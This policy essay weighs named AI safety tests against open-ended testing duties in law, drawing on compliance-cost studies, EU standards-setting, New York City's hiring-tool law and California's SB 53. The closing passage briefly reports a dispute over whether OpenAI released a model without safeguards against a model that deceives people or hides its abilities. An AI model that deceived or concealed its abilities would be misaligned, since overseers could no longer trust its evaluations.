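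In their numerical example, if one unit is worth $10 million, extra care at each company brings the public a benefit of $5 million. That care costs some companies $1 million and others $10 million, and changing course later costs $500,000. The regulator doesn't know what share of companies have low costs, and considers every share equally likely. If it must decide at the start, it requires no extra care, because the average cost of $5.5 million is greater than the benefit. If it waits, it can require extra care whenever more than 55 per cent of companies turn out to have low costs. On average, waiting produces a net gain of about $760,000 per company, after subtracting what some companies pay to change course.

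Open-ended duties therefore do better when companies' costs differ in ways the regulator can't see and later adjustment is cheap. If changing course costs more than the extra care would cost a low-cost company, the companies all start by doing the same thing. The regulator then learns nothing from watching them and might as well have fixed the requirement at the start.

An AI developer's cost of adjustment depends a good deal on how it releases its models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can run another test after release and withdraw the model if the result is bad. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can keep their copies whatever a later test shows. An open-ended duty that a regulator specifies after release therefore suits a developer that hosts its model much better than one that has published the weights.

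Waiting causes another problem when an industry has only about ten leading companies. In the model, a small bank can't influence the final requirement, but a bank that is large relative to the market can hold back on purpose because it knows the regulator will hesitate to demand an expensive change. Frontier developers could similarly keep their testing modest so that the "state of the art" stayed modest. A court could still follow *The T.J. Hooper* and find the whole industry careless, but it would need evidence that better tests were available.

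A requirement fixed in advance removes this opportunity, at least in the model, where the regulator weighs everyone's costs and benefits. A real developer might instead lobby over the test's content before it is written. The small number of frontier developers is therefore a reason to prefer a named test on Kotowski and colleagues' analysis, but a reason to avoid one on Kaplow's.

### A precise text can still be hard to apply

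All these comparisons assume that a precise law is cheap to follow once someone has written it. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities to explain why it might not be. A rule is "transparent" if its words have a well-defined meaning that the people it covers agree on. It is "accessible" if they can easily apply it to their own situation, and "congruent" if it leads to the behaviour the rule-maker wanted.

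Diver illustrated this with three ways to say when airline pilots must stop flying. A ban on pilots over 60 is transparent and easy to apply, but it grounds many who are fit to fly and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. A ban on anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, but people will disagree about whom it covers. The third version uses tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The tables might separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite well, and every entry is clear, but they are laborious to apply.

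A properly specified AI evaluation has rules on tools, attempts and scoring, so it looks more like the tables than the age limit. A developer whose model works with different software may have to rebuild part of the test, then ask its lawyers whether the new version still counts as the named test. Shorter instructions would make the test easier to run but the scores harder to compare. S, the saving from naming a test, could therefore be much smaller than it looks from the statute.

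Thresholds based on training compute have the opposite weakness. In Diver's terms, they are transparent and accessible but may not be congruent, because compute is only a proxy for capability. Capability is itself a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out.

A legislature might compromise by listing the factors that matter. Diver thought such lists add little transparency unless the law also defines each factor and its weight. Judge Bernal viewed the list of topics in California's training data law more favorably, but only in deciding whether the law was probably constitutional. California's frontier AI law lists ten matters that a developer's framework must discuss, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

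These qualities can be roughly measured. Diver suggested asking a sample of the people a rule covers to apply it to hypothetical cases. Their agreement with each other would measure transparency, their agreement with the rule-maker would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He considered this an expensive way to get imperfect measurements, but it might be practical with only ten frontier developers. A regulator could describe the same imaginary model to all of them and ask what tests a draft duty would require. If their plans were similar, the duty would be clearer than its wording suggests, and naming a test would save less.

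### If nobody knows which test is adequate

Kaplow's inequality assumes that a legislature can find the right content for a law if it spends enough on research. The research may cost $20 million or $200 million, but it will eventually show how to dispose of dry-cleaning fluid. Kotowski and colleagues make a similar assumption, since their regulator knows how much good the extra care will do and is uncertain only about its cost. For some dangerous capabilities of AI models, perhaps nobody yet knows which test is adequate, and spending more on drafting won't produce the answer by the time the law takes effect.

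The legislature could still name a test, and do it cheaply, by choosing one that developers already run. They would then know what the law required and would save on lawyers. But they would know no more than before about whether their models were dangerous. Naming a test removes legal uncertainty and leaves scientific uncertainty where it was. To allow for this, the inequality needs another term:

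N × (S − E) > D

where E is the expected extra harm, per application, from relying on the named test instead of the testing that companies would otherwise have done.

Even a fairly small E can reverse the result. In the example with ten frontier developers, S was $500,000 a year for each. Suppose the developers drop some better tests of their own once the law names one. If this raises each developer's annual chance of causing a $1 billion incident by 0.06 percentage points, E is $600,000 a year for each, and the named test does more harm than good even if drafting it was free. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the calculation can't settle whether to name a test. It does show that the answer depends much more on the quality of the test than on legal fees.

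E could also be negative. A careless developer might test less or test worse if left to choose, and a mediocre compulsory test would then be an improvement. The legislature could try to get this benefit without the harm by requiring the named test on top of a general duty to test adequately. Developers would then have less reason to drop their better tests, but they would again be unsure what "adequately" means. Treating the named test as sufficient provides much of the certainty, but it also makes a bad test dangerous.

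If experts can't say which test is adequate, though, that doesn't necessarily justify an open-ended duty, because a developer's lawyers and a judge can't say either. Kaplow makes a related point about courts that leave a legal question open until a suitable case comes along. Delay mainly helps by allowing time to gather information, but a case may supply only one data point, and commissioning a study could be more efficient. A legislature can also revise a precise law when it learns more.

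This reply is particularly strong for catastrophic risks, because there should be very few cases to learn from. But it supports funding research now, which doesn't require making any particular test compulsory. While the research continues, an open-ended duty lets developers try different methods, and outsiders can compare them if the developers publish enough detail. A named test would probably draw much of that effort towards one method.

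The cost of over-compliance is also harder to judge when nobody knows the right amount to spend on testing. The developer that spent $25 million wasted $10 million only if it should have spent $15 million. The extra $10 million could be waste, or it could pay for the test that finds the problem. A survey of compliance costs couldn't show which without evidence of what the testing achieves.

A legislature can make some duties specific before the science of testing is settled. It could require developers to report how many attempts a model had at each task and which tools it could use, since that information will be useful whichever test turns out to be best. Some uses of AI also have better-established measures than others. Employers and regulators have compared hiring rates between groups for decades, so a law on hiring software can name that comparison now, although people still disagree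 about how large a gap should count against an employer.

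## What does compliance cost, and does it weigh more on small developers?

There is no good public estimate of what the frontier AI laws cost the companies they cover. The best-known figures are for the EU's rules on high-risk systems, and they range from about €6,000 for one system to about €400,000 for a small company, depending on which costs are included. None isolates the cost of legal uncertainty, which a named test is supposed to reduce. Evidence from other fields suggests that compliance weighs more on small companies. But this is mainly a reason to be specific in laws on uses of AI such as hiring, because the American frontier laws already exempt small developers from their heaviest duties.

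A company under a testing law has to run the tests, document them and pay lawyers to work out whether it has done enough. It may also delay a release while the lawyers decide, or run more tests than the law requires.

### Running the tests

Automated tests are cheap by the standards of AI development. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported spending $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, cost $109. Tests of agents, which use software tools over many steps, cost more. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, published that October, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 an attempt. These are the prices an outsider pays, while a developer testing its own model pays only for the computing.

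Building a test can cost far more than running it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, needed more than 1,500 hours of skilled work to measure how long humans take to do the tasks in its HCAST test suite. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would cost more than $150,000 before anyone runs a model. Developers who share a test can split the cost of building it, which modestly favours naming tests in law, although they could share one without a law.

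Tests with human participants cost more than other tests. In early 2024 OpenAI reported recruiting 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to see whether GPT-4 helped them plan the creation of a biological threat, compared with using the internet alone. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that evaluations of this kind could be manageable for a large company but prohibitive for a smaller one, though they don't estimate the cost.

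How much naming a test saves developers therefore depends heavily on the test. A law that named a set of multiple-choice questions would be much cheaper to comply with than a duty that experts read as requiring a human study, but most of the saving would come from requiring less work.

### The dispute over the EU's estimates

The European Commission paid for the most detailed estimate before it proposed the AI Act in 2021. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and its partners took an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated how many hours each of the proposed requirements for high-risk systems would take and multiplied these by a wage. The total was €29,277, or 17 per cent of the cost of the system:

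| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 37% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | 15% |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 12% |
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |

Robustness and accuracy, the closest of these to testing, comes to about 6 per cent of the cost of the system. The study separately priced a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it would cost €71,400 a year.

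The Commission's own proposal gave a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify that it complied. The proposal counted human oversight as a cost to the system's users rather than its developer, but that explains only part of the gap.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises EU technology rules, drew far more alarming conclusions from the CEPS study. In a 2021 report, it predicted that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to offer a high-risk system, which would cut its profits by 40 per cent. The €400,000 is roughly the CEPS study's highest estimate of the cost of setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year.

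CEPS researchers replied that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that weren't already doing any of the work voluntarily. A company that already had a quality management system wouldn't have to build another.

CEPS made the stronger case about the total cost. €400,000 is still a plausible bad case for a small company that has no formal procedures and is selling its first high-risk system. But nearly all of that spending is on management, which the company would need whether or not the law named a test. The estimates were also predictions based on a draft from before the EU added its chapter on general-purpose models, so they don't cover the testing duty in Article 55.

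For large American developers, the documentation is probably more of a nuisance than a serious expense. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* complains that these developers must send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state every quarter, even when nothing has changed. At a company with $500 million in revenue, a few employees could do this. Reason is more concerned that the paperwork will bury the useful information.

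### Official estimates in the United States

American legislatures usually ask what a bill will cost the state, which is easier to work out than what it will cost companies. For example, an earlier version of a California bill on chatbots for minors would have created a standards board costing the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year, according to the legislative analysis that O'Keefe and Frazier cite.

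California has published fuller estimates for its privacy rules. The official assessment of its 2018 Consumer Privacy Act estimated businesses' initial costs at about $55 billion. It assumed that a company with fewer than 20 employees would spend $50,000 and one with more than 500 would spend $2 million. That works out at $5,000 per employee for a company of ten people and $400 for a company of 5,000. The disadvantage to small companies therefore comes from the assessment's assumptions, not from measured costs.

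In 2024 California's privacy agency estimated that its draft regulations on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After the agency revised the draft in 2025, the estimate fell to about $1.2 billion, largely because the regulations covered fewer activities and phased in the audits. A legislature that wants to reduce costs may therefore achieve more by narrowing a law than by naming tests.

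### Legal advice, delay and uncertainty

The cost of interpreting the law is much harder to find. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate by Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang that the average American company spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Trebbi and Zhang used data on occupations and their tasks. Their figure covers all regulation and doesn't separate the time employees spend deciding what a rule means from the time they spend following it.

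The delay a legal requirement causes can cost more than the paperwork. Before a major project goes ahead, US federal agencies must study its environmental effects. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that these studies took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years, but cost only $250,000 to $2 million. An AI model can be out of date within a year, so even a few weeks' delay could cost a developer more than the tests. But no reliable figure exists for how much delay an unclear testing duty adds.

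Companies sometimes blame regulatory uncertainty for keeping a product off the market. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, give the example of Meta, which cited it when declining to release an advanced model in the EU. Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was largely about whether data protection law allowed it to train models on people's posts, so a law naming AI tests would not have settled the dispute.

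The CEPS study can't fill this gap either, because its method assumes that a company already knows what it must do. Its estimate includes the cost of the hours a company needs to meet a requirement, but not the hours its lawyers spend arguing about what the requirement is. If the duties are unclear, the real cost could be higher than €29,277, or lower if the company guesses that it can do less.

To isolate the cost of uncertainty, researchers would have to compare companies' legal bills and testing budgets before and after a regulator clarified a duty, and ideally do the same for similar companies whose duties did not change. Nobody appears to have done this for AI testing, so claims that vague testing duties cost developers a particular sum, or only a trivial one, are guesses.

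### How either approach can favour incumbents

Legal advice is largely a fixed cost. If advice on what "adequate" testing means costs $500,000, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 5 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The larger company can also spread the cost over more models.

Under an open-ended duty, leading developers also help decide what the law requires, because regulators who have to judge what is "state of the art" will look at what those developers do. If the leading companies run studies with a hundred participants, a smaller rival may have to explain why it didn't. Large developers could therefore gain from lavish testing if the expense hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. But they also have an incentive to keep the state of the art modest, and which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much they worry about competition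 from smaller companies.

Named tests can also favour large developers. A test that needs a secure laboratory or a large simulated network is a fixed cost, as legal advice is, but a small developer can't choose to skip the test. Financial help or a shared public facility could reduce the problem, but someone would have to pay for it. A regulator might also adopt a test that one large developer already runs. That developer would then have almost nothing new to do, while its rivals would have to build the set-up and might have to adapt their models' software to it. Large companies are especially well placed to arrange this when a standards committee writes the test.

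### Who writes the EU's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work on standards for high-risk AI systems to a joint committee, JTC 21. The standards bodies don't publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, looked for them online, particularly on LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who claimed to be involved. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 from civil society (9 per cent).

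Large companies were also better represented than small ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, while the group found only one for most of the European companies. A multinational can join the national standards body of each EU country where it has a branch, and so place its staff in several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager.

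Companies that already have an internal policy have a less obvious advantage, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. Drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so such a company can submit its policy as a first draft. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

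The European Commission gave a different account in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating a complaint from the campaigners. It said it had no official statistics on members' affiliations, but cited a questionnaire launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to the campaigners that industry members were still the majority.

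These counts may differ because they include different people or use different categories. A self-employed consultant might be listed as a consultant in one and an independent in the other. Neither is a full membership list, so the 55 per cent is best treated as a rough estimate from an openly critical source. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since an employee paid to attend every meeting can do more than a volunteer who attends a few.

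Small Business Standards represents small companies on the committee and chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives it an average of €1.65 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. The evidence shows that large companies had the opportunity to shape the standards in their own favour. Nobody could check whether a finished text favoured them, because the Commission had not yet endorsed any standard for the AI Act when it replied.

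### Small kitchens and specific instructions

Some of the best evidence that small businesses benefit from specific instructions comes from the British food industry. In the early 2000s, UK food law combined detailed rules, such as a requirement for hot and cold running water at washbasins, with a much more open duty called hazard analysis. The owner of a food business had to identify the steps critical to food safety and devise adequate procedures to control them. An AI developer with an open-ended testing duty has a similar job.

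Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp of King's College London studied about 80 small catering businesses in England and Wales, examining each one's inspection history, interviewing the owner and assessing the premises themselves. Their 2005 article in *Law & Policy* compared self-assessment with prescriptive advice. *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises* (Yapp and Fairman, 2006) reported that around 42 per cent of owners didn't understand what hazard analysis was or how to do it, and that a quarter of the businesses had never heard of it. Of the rest, only a third had put anything in writing.

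Every business with a written plan had received help from an inspector or a consultant. Inspectors often gave businesses a checklist of points to include, and Yapp and Fairman concluded that hazard analysis worked best where local authorities did this. The supposedly open-ended duty had become prescriptive because small businesses couldn't manage it otherwise.

The checklists led owners to see the plan as the inspector's responsibility, and only half of the owners who had a plan had ever reviewed it. *Risk Regulation and Compliance* (Hutter and Amodu, 2008) summarises the researchers' earlier work as finding that small firms thought complying meant doing whatever an inspector told them. Food Safety Magazine reports that a survey of 747 small American food businesses found that they also relied heavily on inspectors for training and for help with their policies.

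Lack of knowledge and time were bigger obstacles than money in the British study, affecting 62 and 54 per cent of the businesses respectively, while only about a fifth saw money as decisive. More than four-fifths also distrusted the rules or the inspectors enough to ignore some requirements, including the specific ones, so precise wording didn't guarantee compliance.

The comparison with kitchen inspections is least convincing for frontier developers, whose staff have more expertise in testing than most regulators. It is much more convincing for a recruitment agency that uses AI to screen applicants. Even then, a kitchen inspector who recommends a checklist can draw on decades of knowledge about what makes people ill, and a regulator may not know as much about an AI system.

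### Auditing after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to check the assessment. Companies worth $75 million or less on the stock market paid a median of $1.14 in total audit fees for every $100 of revenue, according to Government Accountability Office figures reported by Fox News in 2006. That was almost nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth more than $1 billion. Some of this gap would exist without the act, because any audit has fixed costs.

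In 2007 the auditors' regulator replaced its standard for these checks with a shorter and less prescriptive one, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued new guidance for managers. Accounting Today reported that the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress the changes would lower costs for small companies. The SEC later surveyed companies and found that, among those subject to the auditor's check, the average cost of complying with section 404 had fallen by 19 per cent, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

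This study can't settle whether open-ended or specific duties cost less, and AI policy has no comparable study of uncertainty. The reform gave auditors more discretion and managers more guidance, so supporters of either kind of duty could claim the saving. Companies were also getting used to the process, which would have reduced costs anyway. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares mostly hadn't had to undergo the auditor's check before 2007, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010, so there is no clean before-and-after comparison for the companies that matter most to the argument.

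Peter Iliev's 2010 study is better evidence of the burden. He compared small companies above the $75 million threshold, which had to comply, with similar ones below it, which could wait, and found that compliance reduced small companies' market value overall. The law's defenders can reply that investors in other companies may have benefited.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that larger companies still spend more on compliance but smaller ones bear a heavier burden, and that the exemptions seem to have helped. In testimony to Congress, Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) cautioned that financial regulation can impose indirect costs on companies of any size. An exemption based on size may therefore spare the companies least able to afford an audit from paying for one, but leave other costs in place elsewhere.

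### Market concentration after the GDPR

The EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had gone by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising.

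Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before GDPR enforcement and six months after. They also found that Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied apps in Google's Play Store and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave. This shows that a law can change who competes in a market, but many of the apps that left had few users.

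The GDPR contains open-ended duties, such as protecting data by "appropriate" measures. But it also restricts what companies may do with personal data, and websites may have felt safer with a well-known supplier. These studies measured the effect of the whole regulation, so they support the claim that regulation can favour large companies, but not the narrower claim that vague wording was responsible.

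### Which small developers the frontier laws reach

The American frontier laws mostly avoid burdening small companies, because their revenue threshold exempts those companies from writing a test plan. Start-ups would therefore gain very little if the statute named the tests a plan must include. The companies that must still write plans are few and rich. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

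But the number of models over the compute threshold will grow. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites the research group Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She warns that covering models that pose no catastrophic risk would impose a "compliance tax". The warning applies more strongly in the EU, which has no revenue threshold to protect small developers. A European developer can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but preparing that case also costs money.

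A company just below a threshold is in a harder position than one far below it, because it may have to prepare for duties that never apply. Trebbi and Zhang found that the share of wages spent on complying with regulation peaks at workplaces with around 500 employees. Some companies also try to stay below a threshold. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies exempt from section 404 invested less and paid more cash to shareholders than comparable companies, apparently to stay under the $75 million line.

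An AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a test plan, but it can adjust how it counts computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed training run. They warn that companies may exploit these ambiguities to stay below the threshold at which the law applies. Naming a test in the law wouldn't resolve the uncertainty about which developers it covers.

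Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger claim to special treatment. They may earn little from a model that anyone can download, and they can't withdraw it after a bad test result. A clear list of tests to run before release would therefore be especially useful to a small non-profit laboratory. Such a laboratory would be exempt from the framework duty in the United States anyway, but not in the EU, because the AI Act's concessions for open-source models don't extend to those with systemic risk. Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba have also published weights, so this argument applies only to small open-weight developers.

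Companies that adapt other companies' models seldom face the frontier duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few small companies could afford that for a frontier model. But a small company that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool can become the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it uses.

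The small-developer argument is strongest for laws on high-risk uses. A company of 30 people that sells software for screening job applicants will fall under the EU's postponed high-risk rules once they apply. The act gives small companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but no general exemption. Such a company may have good engineers but nobody who can turn "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a test plan, much like the caterers who couldn't do a hazard analysis. Companies like this also far outnumber frontier developers, which strengthens the economic case for a precise rule.

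### Will AI make compliance cheap?

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that AI will reduce these costs. They expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, write the required reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators. If they are right, a legislature could wait for compliance to become cheap before imposing a duty. They call this an "automatability trigger".

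Their example is a law against exporting certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model that raises an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 per cent, or halves the cost. The law would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary decided that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones, at a price of at most $10,000 per model. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

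Unlike a revenue threshold, this would cap the cost of testing for every company under the law. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several limits. AI can't shorten a compulsory waiting period, and some tests need human participants. If only a few companies sold the approved system, they could charge high prices. And if models became dangerous before the system was ready, the law would take effect too late.

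The error rates are a bigger obstacle than the paper suggests. Measuring them requires knowing which models are dangerous, and the best way to find out is to run the expensive human studies that the system is supposed to replace. The system would also have to classify about 300 dangerous models without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. There aren't 300 such models to test it on, and it would be unwise to make them. A legislature could accept a much looser error rate, but then the cheaper system's results would be less reassuring.

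The proposal also leaves lawmakers to choose between open-ended duties and named tests. If the government approves one automated system and companies must use it, that system is a named test. O'Keefe and Frazier leave open whether companies could use other methods.

Tao and colleagues examined 12 publicly available tools that claim to check compliance with the EU AI Act. They ran six imaginary AI systems through eight of the tools and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Many reports used vague or conditional language, or repeated the law's requirements without explaining who should do what. The researchers concluded that the tools were useful only for early orientation and could give companies a false sense of compliance.

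However, all 48 reports came from online questionnaires that didn't use AI, and only two of the 12 tools used AI. The study gives a small company good reason not to rely on a free questionnaire, but it is weak evidence about what an AI agent could do with the company's code, test results and the text of the law.

Capable AI agents could reduce the need for named tests as well as the cost of running them. If a small developer can pay an agent a few dollars for a competent reading of an open-ended duty, a law that names the test saves it much less. The agent could explain how regulators and courts have read "state of the art" so far, but it would still have to guess how a judge will read the phrase in the first case about a frontier model.

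## Do named tests make a law easier to enforce and reduce litigation?

A named test makes a breach easier to prove, but proof hasn't been the main obstacle to enforcing AI testing laws so far. New York City's law on hiring tools prescribes a metric, but the city has barely enforced it. Employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and the city rarely checks. There is less evidence that named tests would reduce litigation. Shareholders seem less likely to sue when a company breaches a detailed accounting standard than when it breaches an open-ended one, but a developer that runs a compulsory test can still lose a negligence case.

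### What an enforcer has to prove

Suppose a developer asks its model a few hundred multiple-choice questions about hacking, then releases it without ever having it attack a practice network. If the law requires "adequate" testing, an attorney general has to show what adequate testing of this model would have included and that the developer fell short of it. Both sides will call experts, and the developer's may testify that practice networks are unrealistic and that its rivals also rely on multiple-choice questions.

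If the law requires Cyber Test A, the attorney general only has to prove that the developer never ran it or, where there is a pass mark, that the model failed. The developer can't dispute in court what counts as adequate, because the legislature has decided that.

A violation is harder to prove if the developer ran the test but ran it badly, for example by giving the model too little time or testing an earlier version. The attorney general then needs an expert to review the logs and perhaps repeat the test. The dispute is still narrower than one over whether testing was adequate in general, because the expert can compare what the developer did with the conditions in the law.

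Whether or not a law names a test, the enforcer also has to discover the breach and show that the law covers the company. In New York City these problems have mattered more than the choice of test.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores or ranks people for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year to measure bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

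The law's metric is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

For a tool that produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

American employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may post it and keep using the tool.

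For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

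Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. Compliance with the posting rule would be 100% if only those 14 used a covered tool, but about 10% if half of the 267 did. The study uses the term "null compliance" to mean that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

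In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local government, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors found enforcement "ineffective". They made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

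Some of these concerned whether the auditor was independent or which data and methods it had used, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Checking compliance therefore takes some expertise even when the law prescribes the metric. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that DCWP could have asked the city's technology office for help but did not do so consistently.

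### The metric, the scope or the enforcement

The metric was probably the smallest of the law's problems. Because everyone had to use the same calculation, the Comptroller's staff could list specific defects in the companies' reports. That would have been much harder if the law had only told employers to check for bias "adequately". The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason. This limits what the public learns about smaller groups, but it doesn't explain why so few employers posted a report.

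The law's scope is a much better explanation. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and both give its score 40 per cent of the weight. If the first gives the remaining 60 per cent to an interview, the law doesn't apply to it. If the second divides the 60 per cent equally between an interview, a written exercise and references, it needs an audit. Outsiders can't see these weights, and an employer can change them to avoid the law.

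Weak enforcement made this worse. DCWP mostly waited for complaints. It told the city council that it had not received a significant number and described an "education-first approach". But applicants seldom know which software ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the result, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. *Null Compliance* blamed the law, which it said gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found that the law did allow proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it.

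DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That evidence would have been hard to find, because DCWP's review covered only companies that had already published an audit and so couldn't have caught an employer that ignored the law altogether.

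The missing pass mark may also have kept some audits private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it, so the published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. A low ratio can't breach Local Law 144, but it can help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. A discrimination suit could cost much more than the fine for not posting, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a whole year.

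A city could keep the same metric and avoid most of these problems. It could cover any software that scores applicants, require employers to file their audits with the regulator, and check a random sample of employers that filed nothing. Frontier AI laws already define their scope better than Local Law 144 does, because an enforcer can establish a company's revenue much more easily than how much weight its managers gave a score.

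### Enforcing a developer's own promises

California's SB 53 holds each large developer to its own published framework, which could give the attorney general much of the benefit of a named test. A developer can hardly object that it had no notice of commitments it wrote itself. How well this works depends on how clearly the developer wrote them.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said that OpenAI appeared to have released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without special safeguards required by its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards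 against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had relied on proxy tests and expert judgement because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

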